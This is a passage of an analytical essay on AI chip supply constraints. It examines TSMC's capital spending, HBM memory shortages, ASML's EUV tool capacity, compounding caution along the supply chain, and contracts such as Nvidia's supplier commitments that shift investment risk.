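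TSMC spent about $96 billion from 2021 to 2023, close to its plan. The low figure for 2023 was therefore mostly what remained of an older budget, and it came during a slump in the phone and PC markets. TSMC did not enlarge that budget for AI in 2023 or 2024. Wei's rule is that a fab takes two to three years to build, so plants begun in those years would have opened between 2025 and 2027, when AI companies badly needed them.

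TSMC had the money to invest more than it did. In 2024, when its capital expenditure was at its lowest, the company had roughly NT$870 billion left after paying for it. Its cash and marketable securities grew from $98 billion at the end of 2025 to $126 billion in September 2026, during its largest expansion ever.

### A budget that grew during the year

TSMC revised its plans for 2026 as the year went on.

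| Earnings call | Capex plan for 2026 | Forecast revenue growth in 2026 | Gross margin in latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $52–56 billion | Close to 30% | 62.3% |
| July | $60–64 billion | Slightly above 40% | 67.7% |
| October | $60–64 billion | About 44% | 66.4% |

In April the company had already said it would spend near the top of the first range. When an analyst asked in July what had changed since January, Wei said that demand kept rising, customers were pressing for capacity, and tools had become more expensive. Higher tool prices raise spending without adding capacity. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, also said in January that capacity at the newer N2 node costs substantially more to build than the same amount at N3, and that A14 will cost more still. If a unit of capacity cost 20% more in 2026 than in 2025 (a hypothetical figure), a budget 52% larger would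 buy only 27% more capacity.

In October 2026, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its planned capital expenditure unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). It spent $15.7 billion in the second quarter and $13.8 billion in the third. To reach even $60 billion for the year, it would have to average more than $15 billion in the first and fourth quarters, so it could easily spend less than planned.

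Huang has refused to give a figure for any year after 2026. In January he said that capex over the next three years would be "significantly higher" than the $101 billion of the last three, and in July he strengthened this to "even more significantly higher". The $101 billion total is easy to exceed. If TSMC spends $62 billion in 2026 and the survey average of $75 billion in 2027, it will pass that total in two years.

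TSMC's capex has grown roughly in step with its revenue. It was about a third of revenue in 2024 and 2025, and the 2026 plan comes to roughly 35%. (techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* gives a ratio of around 30% for the past three years.) If TSMC had wanted to build ahead of AI demand, it would have let the ratio rise.

### TSMC's forecast and its customers' spending

In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a "mid-to-high-fifties" percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, a nine- or tenfold increase overall. It expected its total revenue to grow by about 25% a year over the same period, which would triple it. Accelerators accounted for a high-teens percentage of revenue in 2025, or roughly $22 billion.

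TSMC's January forecast for total revenue is out of date. After growth of 36% in 2025 and about 44% in 2026, the company would need only 16% a year from 2027 to 2029 to meet it. TSMC has not published a new forecast. In July, Wei said only that AI growth was "stronger than what we said before". Forecasts that treat the January numbers as TSMC's current view will probably be too low.

The forecast is also hard to convert into computing power because Wei measures it in dollars of chips sold. When an analyst asked in January how many tokens or gigawatts it was based on, Wei answered that each Nvidia generation doubles or triples performance and that he had "lost the track".

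Stratechery finds that hyperscalers' capex grew faster than TSMC's before 2026, and that they also plan faster growth for that year. This supports the view that TSMC is more cautious than its customers. But the difference in growth is a poor measure of the chip shortage, because hyperscalers also spend on land, buildings, power equipment and memory, and Amazon's figure includes its retail business. Timing also differs, since a hyperscaler's capex in 2026 mostly buys chips from fabs that TSMC paid for years earlier.

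### How TSMC plans capacity

TSMC estimates demand from the bottom up, by collecting its customers' product plans, and from the top down, by estimating how large the market for AI and other computing will become. It knows the product plans well because customers start working with it at least two to three years before they need the chips. Managers then choose a capacity that should keep the fabs well used "through the cycle", in Huang's words, including the bad years.

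The two estimates tend to disagree. Wei said in July that he believes every customer tells him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If two chip designers each expect to win 60% of a market of 100 million chips, their forecasts add up to 120 million, even though neither has lied or placed a duplicate order. TSMC has to cut the total, and Wei admitted that its judgment "might not be correct".

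For AI, TSMC also talks to the cloud companies that buy chips from its direct customers, such as Nvidia. In January an analyst asked Wei about the risk of a bubble. Wei said he was "very nervous" too, and had spent the previous three or four months talking to cloud providers, "all of them". They showed him evidence that AI was improving their businesses and financial returns. He also checked their finances and concluded that they were "very rich". Asked whether good times could last another three to five years, he said he did not know, though AI looked "endless" to him.

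TSMC then checks whether anyone will be able to use the chips. Wei said in January that the company had looked at the supply of power, turbines, server racks and cooling. In July he said it was also tracking data center projects, building by building, to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October, according to the transcript in 张's report, TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at data centers in the United States, and Wei was satisfied with what they found.

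These questions are mostly about how the boom could fail, as the bad news principle would predict. Wei was more interested in whether the buyers were solvent and the demand was real than in how large the market might become.

The checks partly protect TSMC against the kind of phantom orders that hurt Cisco in 2001. They are less useful against a slump later in the decade. Cloud companies want TSMC to build more, so they have a reason to sound confident. An inspection in 2026 also cannot show whether there will be data centers and power for chips from a fab that TSMC has not yet built. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but he said he was not sure whether demand would dip before then.

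### Who pays when a foundry builds too little

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argued in January 2026 that TSMC's caution was rational for TSMC and expensive for everyone else.

His first premise, that overbuilding would hurt TSMC badly, is sound, although he exaggerates how much of a foundry's cost is fixed.

He then argues that TSMC's flat spending after ChatGPT caused the present shortage, and that the 2026 budget will do little to relieve it before 2028. The dates fit this argument for wafers, but less well for AI chips as a whole, because packaging and then memory were scarcer than wafers in 2024 and 2025.

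The third premise is that the risk TSMC avoids passes to cloud companies, which lose revenue if TSMC builds too little because they cannot serve all their customers. Thompson quotes executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta who all described demand for computing that they could not fully meet. But a lack of computing capacity can have several causes, and Google's finance chief also mentioned the pace of server deployment and data center construction. Better evidence that chips were the main limit comes secondhand from Wei, who said that when he asked a cloud provider about electricity, it told him to worry about TSMC's silicon first.

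In the earlier example of a $20 billion fab, the foundry gains $7.3 billion by waiting a year, before counting the first year's profit. Suppose the delay also costs cloud companies $9 billion, in today's money, in profits they would have made with the fab's chips. The foundry and its customers would together be $1.7 billion better off if the foundry built now, but it still waits because its customers bear the $9 billion loss.

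Thompson concludes that only competition will change TSMC's behavior. Asking TSMC to build more means asking it to take on a risk it has already declined. If TSMC feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel, it would invest more, and that rival's fabs would add capacity too.

Each customer has good reason to stay with TSMC. Getting a chip to work on another company's process takes years, and switching saves little because the processor is a small part of the system's cost. If the chip is late or performs badly, the customer may lose a product generation. A customer that helped Intel become a serious competitor would bear this risk alone, while all of TSMC's customers would benefit from the extra capacity.

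Competition can make a foundry take account of its customers' losses, but so can a contract that shifts the risk back to the customers, so the word "only" in Thompson's conclusion is too strong. In the example, customers could pay the foundry $8 billion to build now, and both sides would gain.

### What TSMC did after January

TSMC raised the midpoint of its 2026 budget by 15% within six months. It also announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which brought the total there to $265 billion and would pay for at least four more fabs and packaging plants. These increases count against Thompson's view that TSMC would take more risk only under competitive pressure, since that view implies its plans should have stayed roughly the same until a rival became credible. In October Wei said that nearly 20 fabs were under construction worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab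 chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* reports that he also said TSMC was looking at sites outside Arizona, including Texas.

When analysts asked when TSMC would invest the $100 billion, Wei said that the company had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers' needs. An announcement without dates leaves TSMC free to stop, so it should count for much less in a supply forecast than the 2026 budget.

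On the July call, an analyst recalled that TSMC had shown a chart at a technical event projecting that N2-family capacity would grow by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and combined N3 and N5 capacity by about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. Wei replied that the numbers were now "bigger". Even at the original 70% rate, N2-family capacity would nearly triple from 2026 to 2028.

TSMC's new N3 fabs fit poorly with Thompson's argument, because TSMC has no rival at that node, in Nenni's judgment. A company that invested only under threat would have spent the extra money elsewhere. TSMC attributed the fabs to strong customer demand, and neither of the two reasons Wei gave for the July budget increase was competition.

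However, TSMC's rivals were also getting stronger, which makes the test harder to interpret. When Wei was asked in July whether competitors' plans affected TSMC's capacity decisions, he said that the company considered competition every time and called it "number one". In October he said that TSMC did not want to leave business to others and wanted every opportunity it could get. Thompson could fairly reply that these statements suggest TSMC had started to worry about losing customers.

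He was also right that the shortage would not end quickly. In July an analyst said investors assumed demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked if the true gap was much larger. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big".

### How soon Samsung or Intel could matter

Samsung has money from its memory business, which was extremely profitable in 2026, and Intel has the support of the US government. In January an analyst said that the US president had mentioned Nvidia and Apple as possible partners for Intel. Wei told investors that Intel was a "formidable" competitor but that money alone would not make it competitive. He contrasted choosing a foundry with buying milk at 7-Eleven, since a chip designer who dislikes one foundry cannot simply go to the next.

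Wei says it takes two to three years to design a product for an advanced process and another one to two years to ramp it up. In July he put the whole process at about five years. He has an interest in making a switch sound difficult, but chip designers do have to adapt their designs to each foundry's process. If his figures are right, a company that chose Intel or Samsung at the end of 2026 would reach large volumes between late 2029 and late 2031. Companies that began earlier could be ready sooner.

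A rival is unlikely to make many additional AI accelerators before 2030 unless its customers have already done much of the design work. It could influence TSMC earlier, because TSMC would have to respond while customers were still choosing a manufacturer. Intel's packaging could also matter sooner, since Intel can package processors made by TSMC.

### Three explanations for the slow start

TSMC may have been slow to invest because it gained by waiting for better information, because it had enough market power to profit from scarcity, or because it underestimated AI.

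| | Value of waiting | Market power | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Rise in a shortage | Rise until no customer has to queue | Rise in a shortage, then ease |
| Margins | High before new fabs look worthwhile | High, and stay high | Unexpectedly high, then return to normal |
| Speed of response | Slow while a collapse looks likely, fast afterwards | Slow even when demand is clear | Fast once the forecast changes |
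| Reaction to rivals | Invests sooner | Invests sooner | Little or none |

TSMC's prices are evidence against the simplest market-power explanation, that the company restricts output to profit from scarcity. Such a company should raise prices until nobody has to queue, but TSMC had a long queue. Wei said in July that he would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold because his customers could not survive it, and he joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. An analyst estimated in January that TSMC's average wafer price had risen about 20% a year for two years, but that includes a shift toward newer, more expensive nodes. Huang said the benefit from higher prices had only just covered TSMC's cost inflation.

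The queue also weakens a monopolist's usual reason to limit investment, which is to protect the price of its existing output. If customers are queuing at today's price, TSMC can open another fab without cutting that price, at least until the shortage ends.

A dominant supplier might nevertheless keep prices moderate, because very high prices would give customers a reason to spend years helping Intel or Samsung. TSMC can also use its position in other ways, such as deciding who gets scarce wafers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that supply chain sources heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly on the October call.

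TSMC's gross margin rose from about 56% in 2024 to 60% in 2025 and more than 66% in the second and third quarters of 2026. Its stated long-term goal is 56% or higher. The rise is consistent with all three explanations, because any shortage fills fabs and spreads fixed costs over more wafers. The small dip in the third quarter is weak evidence about scarcity, since Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes it to rising shipments of N2 chips. Margins in 2028 and 2029 will be more informative, because the fabs TSMC is paying for now should be producing in volume by then. If demand is still strong and TSMC keeps margins near 66% by again building less than customers want, a one-time forecasting error will no longer be a good explanation.

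The speed of TSMC's response is more consistent with waiting and forecasting error than with market power. More than two years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the first large increase in capex. After Wei finished his talks with cloud providers, TSMC raised its budget twice in about six months, including the increase in the January plan. If TSMC had wanted to prolong the shortage, it would have had little reason to raise its budget so quickly.

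It is harder to tell whether TSMC underestimated AI demand or was waiting for proof of it, because either would have led to the same spending in 2023. Its record does suggest that its forecasts have been too low. It expected revenue to grow by close to 30% in 2026, and growth will probably reach 44%, a difference of about $17 billion. But its best fabs were full, so it cannot have beaten the forecast just by finding more buyers. It must have made more wafers than it expected, sold them at higher prices, or sold a larger share of expensive ones. Some of the gap may also come from habitual caution, as Wei told analysts in January that "we used to be conservative, you know that".

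By January 2026, TSMC was predicting that its accelerator revenue would grow nine- or tenfold over five years, so a low forecast no longer explained its caution about investing. Its chief executive was still worried about a disaster, which suggests that the company was waiting for more certainty before committing to new factories.

On balance, TSMC seems to have misjudged demand in 2023 and 2024, then waited for evidence that it would last. Market power is a weaker explanation for the delay, but it limited what TSMC lost by waiting. TSMC could take two years to decide because its customers had no alternative supplier, and it earned record margins during that time.

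## Memory makers and lithography suppliers face the same choice

If TSMC had built more fabs in 2023, AI companies might still have run short of chips. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, and both the processor and the memory depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools from ASML. Each of these companies must decide separately how much capacity to build for demand that may not last.

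In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel measures quantities of AI chips by the electricity their data centers draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. He estimates that filling a one-gigawatt data center with Nvidia's Rubin systems takes roughly 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the type of memory used to make HBM.

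For a given chip design, these proportions are nearly fixed. Suppose TSMC can supply 1.1 million N3 wafers in a year, enough for 20 gigawatts of systems, but memory makers can supply only 2.55 million DRAM wafers, enough for 15 gigawatts. The industry can then complete only 15 gigawatts, and another N3 fab would not raise that total until the memory makers expanded too.

This gives every supplier an extra reason to wait, because its new fab may earn little if the others don't build. TSMC tries to find out beforehand whether other suppliers will have enough capacity. According to Patel, it checked the capacity of circuit board and memory makers before it gave Nvidia more N3 wafers.

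### Three or four wafers for one

AI companies pay for HBM because of its bandwidth, the amount of data it can send to the processor each second. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, and its connections to memory have to fit along the edge of the chip. One stack of HBM4, the generation used with Rubin, takes up 11–13 millimeters of that edge. It has 2,048 connections that each carry about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of roughly 2,500 gigabytes a second. In the same space, ordinary DDR5 memory delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. AI companies therefore can't simply switch to ordinary memory when HBM runs short.

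A wafer of HBM holds only a third to a quarter as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Vertical connections and the circuits for the wide interface take up space that could hold memory cells. Stacking causes further losses, since one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 98% chance of bonding correctly, only 78% of stacks would work.

AI companies already buy nearly all HBM, but Patel estimates that consumer devices such as phones and PCs still account for more than half of memory demand. Memory makers can move some of those wafers to HBM, but a wafer yields only about a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. Suppose phones and PCs use half of all DRAM wafers and device makers cut purchases by a quarter. That would free an eighth of all DRAM wafers, but the HBM made from them would hold only as many bits as ordinary DRAM made from 3–4% of the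 total.

Some of this shift is probably happening. In March, Patel's firm projected that phone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. He expected sales of cheap phones to fall most, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. Cheap phones also contain less memory, so this decline would free less memory than one spread evenly across all phones.

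### Nowhere to put the tools

Cleanroom space limits how fast memory makers can expand. They lost money in 2023, and Patel says they went three to four years without building new fabs. He argues that the need for more memory was already visible in 2024, because AI models that reason at length have to hold more data in memory. Memory prices took about a year to reflect that need, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building. Since a memory fab takes about two years to build, he expected little new cleanroom space before late 2027 or 2028.

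The three companies tried to shorten that wait in 2026. Micron bought an existing fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips, while SK Hynix and Samsung looked for ways to get more out of the fabs they had. All three are also adding capacity, Reuters reported in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026). In its first-quarter results video, ASML (2026) said its memory and logic customers were raising capex and trying to ramp up faster, and that long-term commitments from their own customers were behind much of the demand.

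The seller in Micron's purchase got money back, but it found a buyer during a severe shortage. The decision to build a fab depends on the resale price in a slump, so this sale doesn't show that fab investment is less irreversible than the theory assumes.

Converting other kinds of fabs would not help much. According to Patel, nobody can quickly turn a logic fab into a DRAM fab, or make DRAM in a fab designed for flash storage. Even moving an existing DRAM fab to the next generation requires a lot of new equipment.

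### When ordinary memory pays better

High prices for ordinary memory make HBM less attractive to produce. Patel estimates that the price of phone DRAM rose from $3–4 per gigabyte to about $12 by March 2026. If a gigabyte of HBM uses three times as much wafer area, it had to sell for $9–12 before the increase to earn as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM, and about $36 afterward, not counting the cost of stacking. A manufacturer that had already agreed to sell HBM for less would have earned more by using the same wafers for phone memory.

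This should hold back HBM supply only until its price catches up, and AI companies can afford to pay more than phone makers. Nvidia was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers in March. The effect on cost may last longer. Patel put memory at about 30% of the largest technology companies' 2026 capex and expected its price to at least double again. If the price doubled and nothing else changed, the same equipment would cost 30% more and a fixed budget would buy 23% less of it. A forecast that converts AI spending into chips at last year's prices would miss this increase.

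High prices for ordinary memory also make a new DRAM fab a safer investment, because the owner can sell to phone and PC makers if AI demand is lower than expected. That protection would fail if a glut hit the whole memory market, as one did in 2007.

### From gigawatts to lithography machines

Patel expected cleanrooms to be the main limit on chipmaking in 2026 and 2027, with EUV tools becoming the main limit by 2028 or 2029. He based this on a calculation that counts EUV passes, each of which prints a layer across a whole wafer. An N3 wafer has about 70 printed layers, about 20 of which need EUV.

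| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| N3 passes per gigawatt (55,000 wafers × 20) | 1.1 million |
| Passes for N5 and DRAM wafers | About 0.9 million |
| Total passes per gigawatt | About 2 million |
| Passes per tool per year (75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime) | 591,000 |
| Tools needed to make one gigawatt of chips a year | 3.4 |
| Tools in the world at the end of 2030 | About 700 |
| Most that 700 tools could make in a year | About 207 gigawatts |

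Patel rounds these results to 3.5 tools and 200 gigawatts, so his arithmetic is sound. His total number of tools is also consistent with his estimates. He estimates that chipmakers already had 250–300 and that ASML would make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and just over 100 a year by the end of the decade. If output rises steadily between those figures, ASML would add about 430 by the end of 2030, for a total of about 680–730.

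The total is slightly too high for 2030 because tools that ship that year will print few chips before it ends. ASML builds each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months. Counting only tools shipped by the end of 2029 lowers the maximum to about 170–185 gigawatts.

The same figures suggest why EUV tools were not yet the main constraint in 2026. Patel expected US data centers to add about 20 gigawatts that year. If all of that capacity were Rubin systems, making the chips would occupy just under 70 tools, or about a quarter of those in use.

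### How firm the 200-gigawatt limit is

Tool speed is the weakest assumption. According to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), ASML specifies 260 wafers an hour for its NXE:3800F tool and expects a stronger light source to allow about 330 by 2031. Patel uses 75 and says he ignored tool improvements to keep the example simple. A fab won't reach the specified speed on every layer, because some layers need more light and so take longer, and older tools are slower. But if tools averaged 110 passes an hour, the limit would rise to about 300 gigawatts.

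The number of passes per wafer is likely to change too. ASML says memory and logic makers are both using EUV for more layers. If an N3 wafer needed 25 passes instead of 20, the limit would fall to about 180 gigawatts. But memory makers hope to introduce 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically within one chip, at the end of this decade or early in the next. Patel expects 3D DRAM to drastically cut the number of EUV passes needed per bit.

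Patel acknowledges that AI will not get every tool, because phones, PCs and other products also need them. With half of the world's EUV capacity, AI companies could get about 100 gigawatts a year. The tools also have to be in the right fabs, because a memory maker's spare EUV capacity does not relieve a shortage of processors if TSMC has none to spare.

Computing power can also grow under a fixed limit in gigawatts. If a new generation of chips performs twice as many operations per watt and uses the same number of EUV passes per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts of those chips will provide twice as much compute as 200 gigawatts of the previous generation.

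Patel thinks AI companies might fall back on older fabs that don't use EUV if compute became valuable enough, but he expects the chips to perform badly. Nvidia's Blackwell can run some models about 20 times as fast as the earlier Hopper generation, although its raw computing speed is only two or three times higher and both use the same generation of process technology. Much of the difference comes from moving data between chips faster. Engineers could bring some of those improvements to older nodes, but a model spread over many weaker chips would still lose time moving data between them.

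AI companies could easily pay ASML more for EUV tools, so money does not limit the number of tools. The 3.5 tools in Patel's calculation cost about $1.2 billion, while a one-gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion. If the data center had to cover the full cost of the tools, doubling their price would add only 2.4% to its cost. The actual increase would be smaller because each tool makes chips for many years.

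There is little sign that ASML is charging its customers much more. It expected to ship over 50% more standard EUV tools in 2026 than in 2025, according to the call transcript *ASML Holding NV*, while Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) gives expected growth in EUV system sales of over 45%. Revenue per tool therefore seems roughly flat, although it also depends on which models customers buy. If ASML isn't raising its prices much, customers who would pay more mostly show it by asking for more machines, and ASML has to decide whether to believe those requests.

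### ASML's changing plans

Patel thought ASML would make only a little over 100 EUV tools a year by 2030, even if it expanded very aggressively. Each tool contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors, made mainly by the German company Zeiss. Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people there do this work. ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. In July, *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) also identified the optics as a constraint.

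That same month, ASML (2026) announced a faster expansion. It expected capacity for about 65 low-NA EUV tools in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. (Low-NA is the standard type of EUV tool. A newer type, High-NA, can print finer patterns.)

| Year | Patel's path, March 2026 | ASML's plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | About 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | About 85 |
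| 2028 | About 87 (interpolated) | 104–110, under investigation |
| 2030 | Just over 100 | Not announced |

The range for 2028 depends on whether the second 30% applies to the 2026 level or the 2027 level. Either way, ASML could reach Patel's 2030 figure two years early. The numbers for 2027 hardly differ, and ASML had already said in April that it could make at least 80 tools that year.

Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October, ASML no longer expected the supply it had planned in July to meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and was looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase for 2028. Its third-quarter sales rose to a record €11.7 billion, from €9.3 billion in the second quarter. Six months earlier, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck, according to KSL's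 *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*.

ASML had underestimated demand for at least a year.

| Date of forecast | ASML's expected sales in 2026 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | No lower than in 2025 |
| January 2026 | €34–39 billion |
| Before the July update | €36–40 billion |
| July 2026 | €43–45 billion |
| October 2026 | €44–45 billion |

The earliest forecast comes from ASML (2025) and the January one from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, which reports ASML's 2025 sales as €32.7 billion. In October 2025, ASML was projecting 2030 sales of €44–60 billion, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary* (2025). ASML now expects to reach the bottom of that range four years early.

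Patel's figure of 100 tools was therefore partly a prediction about how cautious ASML would be. He said that ASML and its suppliers had not tried to expand as fast as possible. When demand rose, ASML found capacity for more tools, and in July it still hoped to meet demand without new cleanroom space. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML has since started building a second large campus in Eindhoven, with work beginning in September. This supports the view that supply is more flexible than current plans suggest.

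However, chip output in 2030 changes much less than the plan does, because each year's tools join a large number already in use. The table starts from 275 existing tools, the middle of Patel's range, and keeps his other assumptions.

| ASML's output of EUV tools | Tools at the end of 2030 | Maximum if AI used them all |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's path | 705 | About 210 gigawatts a year |
| July plan, then 110 a year | 755 | About 220 gigawatts a year |
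| 30% growth every year to 2030 | 865 | About 255 gigawatts a year |

If ASML made about a quarter more tools in 2028 and held output at that level, the 2030 limit would rise by only 7%. Increasing the tools' average speed from 75 to 80 passes an hour would raise it by about as much. Upgrades to existing tools could therefore matter more by 2030 than ASML's new factory space. Service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter, more than ASML had expected, because chipmakers wanted more output from the machines they had. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that the rest of the fab still has to keep up with a faster tool.

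Some of the new tools will also go to companies that have not yet shown they can make advanced chips. ASML told reporters that its July plan allowed for Terafab, the fab that Elon Musk is building in Texas. Patel thought Musk could probably build a cleanroom in a year or two but doubted he could develop a process technology quickly.

### How caution adds up

According to Patel, each company in the supply chain believes in AI a little less than its customer does. Nvidia plans for slightly less compute than OpenAI and Anthropic need, and Nvidia's suppliers plan for even less, in some cases half.

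Small reductions at each stage can add up to a large one. Suppose AI labs ask for 100 units of compute and each company plans for a fixed share of what its customer requests.

| Company | Each plans for 90% | Each plans for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 90 | 80 |
| TSMC | 81 | 64 |
| ASML | 73 | 51 |
| Zeiss | 66 | 41 |

In the last column, no company cuts a request by more than a fifth, but the labs eventually get only 41% of what they wanted, because the company at the end of the chain limits everyone else.

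Toolmakers have a particular reason to be careful. Chipmakers buy most new tools to expand, so tool sales depend on how fast chip output grows. If chipmakers own 300 EUV tools and want 25% more capacity, they order 75. If they want only 10% more the following year, they order about 38. The toolmaker's sales halve even though chip output is still rising. This helps explain why equipment sales fall further than chip sales in a typical downturn.

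ASML faces the same risk on a larger scale. Its July plan would increase the number of tools in use by roughly a quarter in each year from 2026 to 2028, from 275 to about 535. To maintain that pace, shipments also have to rise by about a quarter a year. If chipmakers then wanted only 10% more tools in 2029, they would order about 54, half of what ASML could make.

The calculation of compounding caution probably exaggerates the damage, because it assumes that buyers need everything they request, and buyers ask for too much during a shortage. If a customer needs 100 tools but asks for 125, a supplier that plans for 80% of the request will meet the customer's need exactly. ASML's predicted shortfall for 2027 and 2028 depends on customers' forecasts, which Nordqvist notes can change before the machines arrive. Customers have also asked about ordering tools for 2029 and 2030, but have not necessarily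 bought them. Demand through 2027 is more certain, because by July customers had already booked nearly all of ASML's expanded EUV capacity for that period.

Suppliers can also correct their plans when demand turns out higher than they expected, so the gap doesn't have to be permanent. ASML can see the same spending announcements as everyone else, so it doesn't have to wait for news to pass from the labs through Nvidia and TSMC. TSMC raised its capex plan and ASML raised its tool output, both in July 2026. By then, the slow part was building the factories and machines.

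## Prepayments, purchase guarantees and customer-built fabs

AI companies that want more chips than TSMC and the memory makers plan to produce can offer to take on some of the risk of building new fabs. By the bad news principle, a promise to share losses in a slump should speed up construction more than high prices in a boom would.

### What a guarantee has to be worth

In the earlier example, a $20 billion fab will be worth either $40 billion or $8 billion in a year, with equal odds. At a 10% discount rate, the owner gains $7.3 billion by waiting, before counting the first year's profit. If building now earns extra profit with a present value of $4 billion, the gain from waiting falls to $3.3 billion, and a buyer that wants the fab now has to cover that $3.3 billion.

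The buyer could promise to pay $7.2 billion if demand collapses. The buyer has a 50% chance of having to pay in a year, so the promise is worth 0.5 × 7.2/1.1 = $3.3 billion today. The owner would still recover only $15.2 billion of its $20 billion in the bad case, but it would no longer gain by waiting.

Other arrangements have the same effect.

| What the chipmaker gets for building now | Amount needed ($ billions) |
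|---|---|
| Payment in a year if demand collapses | 7.2 |
| Bonus in a year if demand is strong | 7.2 |
| Deposit today, which it keeps in a slump and credits against purchases in a boom | 6.0 |
| Grant today that it loses by waiting | 3.3 |
| Grant that it could also collect by building later | 6.0 |

The bonus works only if a chipmaker that builds later can't earn it. An ordinary loan does not help, because the owner has to repay it in the slump.

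### Nvidia's promises to its suppliers

The largest known purchase commitments are Nvidia's. The first two figures below come from Fortune (2026), the next two from Nvidia's report for the quarter to July, and the last from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

| End of quarter | Nvidia's supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
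| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

Nvidia's sales in the latest quarter cost it about $29 billion to supply. It has promised its suppliers more than three years of spending at that rate, which makes sense only if it expects to keep growing. Most of the increase in these commitments between April and July was for memory, according to Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, quoted in Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*.

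These commitments are not entirely firm. Nvidia says it can in some cases cancel, reschedule or adjust agreements before it places firm orders, though changes may cost it money. This gives it some room to order more than it needs, as buyers did in past shortages. But the commitments are still partly binding. In the first half of its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in July 2025, Nvidia booked $3.1 billion in costs for purchase obligations it no longer needed after US export rules cut off sales of one of its chips to China.

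Nvidia's commitments give limited support to new fabs because most of the money falls due too early. Of the $279 billion outstanding in July, $267 billion falls due by the end of January 2029. A fab begun in December 2026 would probably not start production before late 2028, so most of the money covers output from fabs that already exist or are under construction. Only $12 billion is left for later years, although a chipmaker deciding on a new fab needs protection against a slump in 2030. Some of the earlier money may be advance payment for later capacity, and Nvidia has not published the same breakdown for the $111 billion it added by October.

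Some of these contracts may also not increase supply. If a memory maker would have produced the chips anyway, a purchase commitment only determines who gets them.

Nvidia gets little of this protection from its own customers. In July it held $2.8 billion in advance payments from customers, about 1% of what it had promised to pay suppliers. It also gives some creditworthy customers between 90 days and a year to pay. If orders fell, Nvidia would bear much of the loss.

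### Offers to pay for memory lines

Memory buyers have gone beyond long-term orders and offered to invest in dedicated production lines at SK Hynix and pay for its EUV tools, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026), a Reuters report. One proposal concerned the first phase of a large fab that SK Hynix is building at Yongin, South Korea. TrendForce's *Big Tech Reportedly Moves In on SK hynix* (2026) adds that even supply agreements lasting three to five years might no longer be enough to secure memory.

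SK Hynix was cautious about these offers. It already had plenty of cash, so it did not need customers' money. Sources told Reuters that the company feared becoming dependent on particular buyers and having to sell to them at lower prices. Another source said that chip suppliers did not want to "pick a horse" in the AI race and see it lose.

Who bears the loss if demand collapses depends more on who owns the tools than on who first pays for them. If a customer lends SK Hynix the money for an EUV tool, SK Hynix still owes that money after the collapse. If the customer instead buys the tool and places it in SK Hynix's fab, the customer is left with the idle machine.

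Chipmakers and buyers have also discussed contracts that set a minimum and a maximum price for each year. The minimum protects the chipmaker in a slump, but the maximum costs it money in a boom. Suppose such a contract adds $7.2 billion to the value of the example fab in a slump and subtracts $7.2 billion in a boom. The chipmaker gains nothing on average, so if it could instead wait and sell at full price in a boom, it would still wait. To bring construction forward, the contract has to add more value in a slump than it subtracts in a boom. This may partly explain why SK Hynix resisted accepting lower prices in exchange for steadier revenue.

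A large deposit avoids that problem. The two sides have also discussed a structure in which customers would pay 30–40% of the cash up front. Samsung said its recent long-term agreements were "binding", unlike earlier ones, but did not explain how. A contract that a customer can leave cheaply gives the supplier little protection, since the customer will want to leave just when prices have collapsed.

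### Subsidies and deadlines

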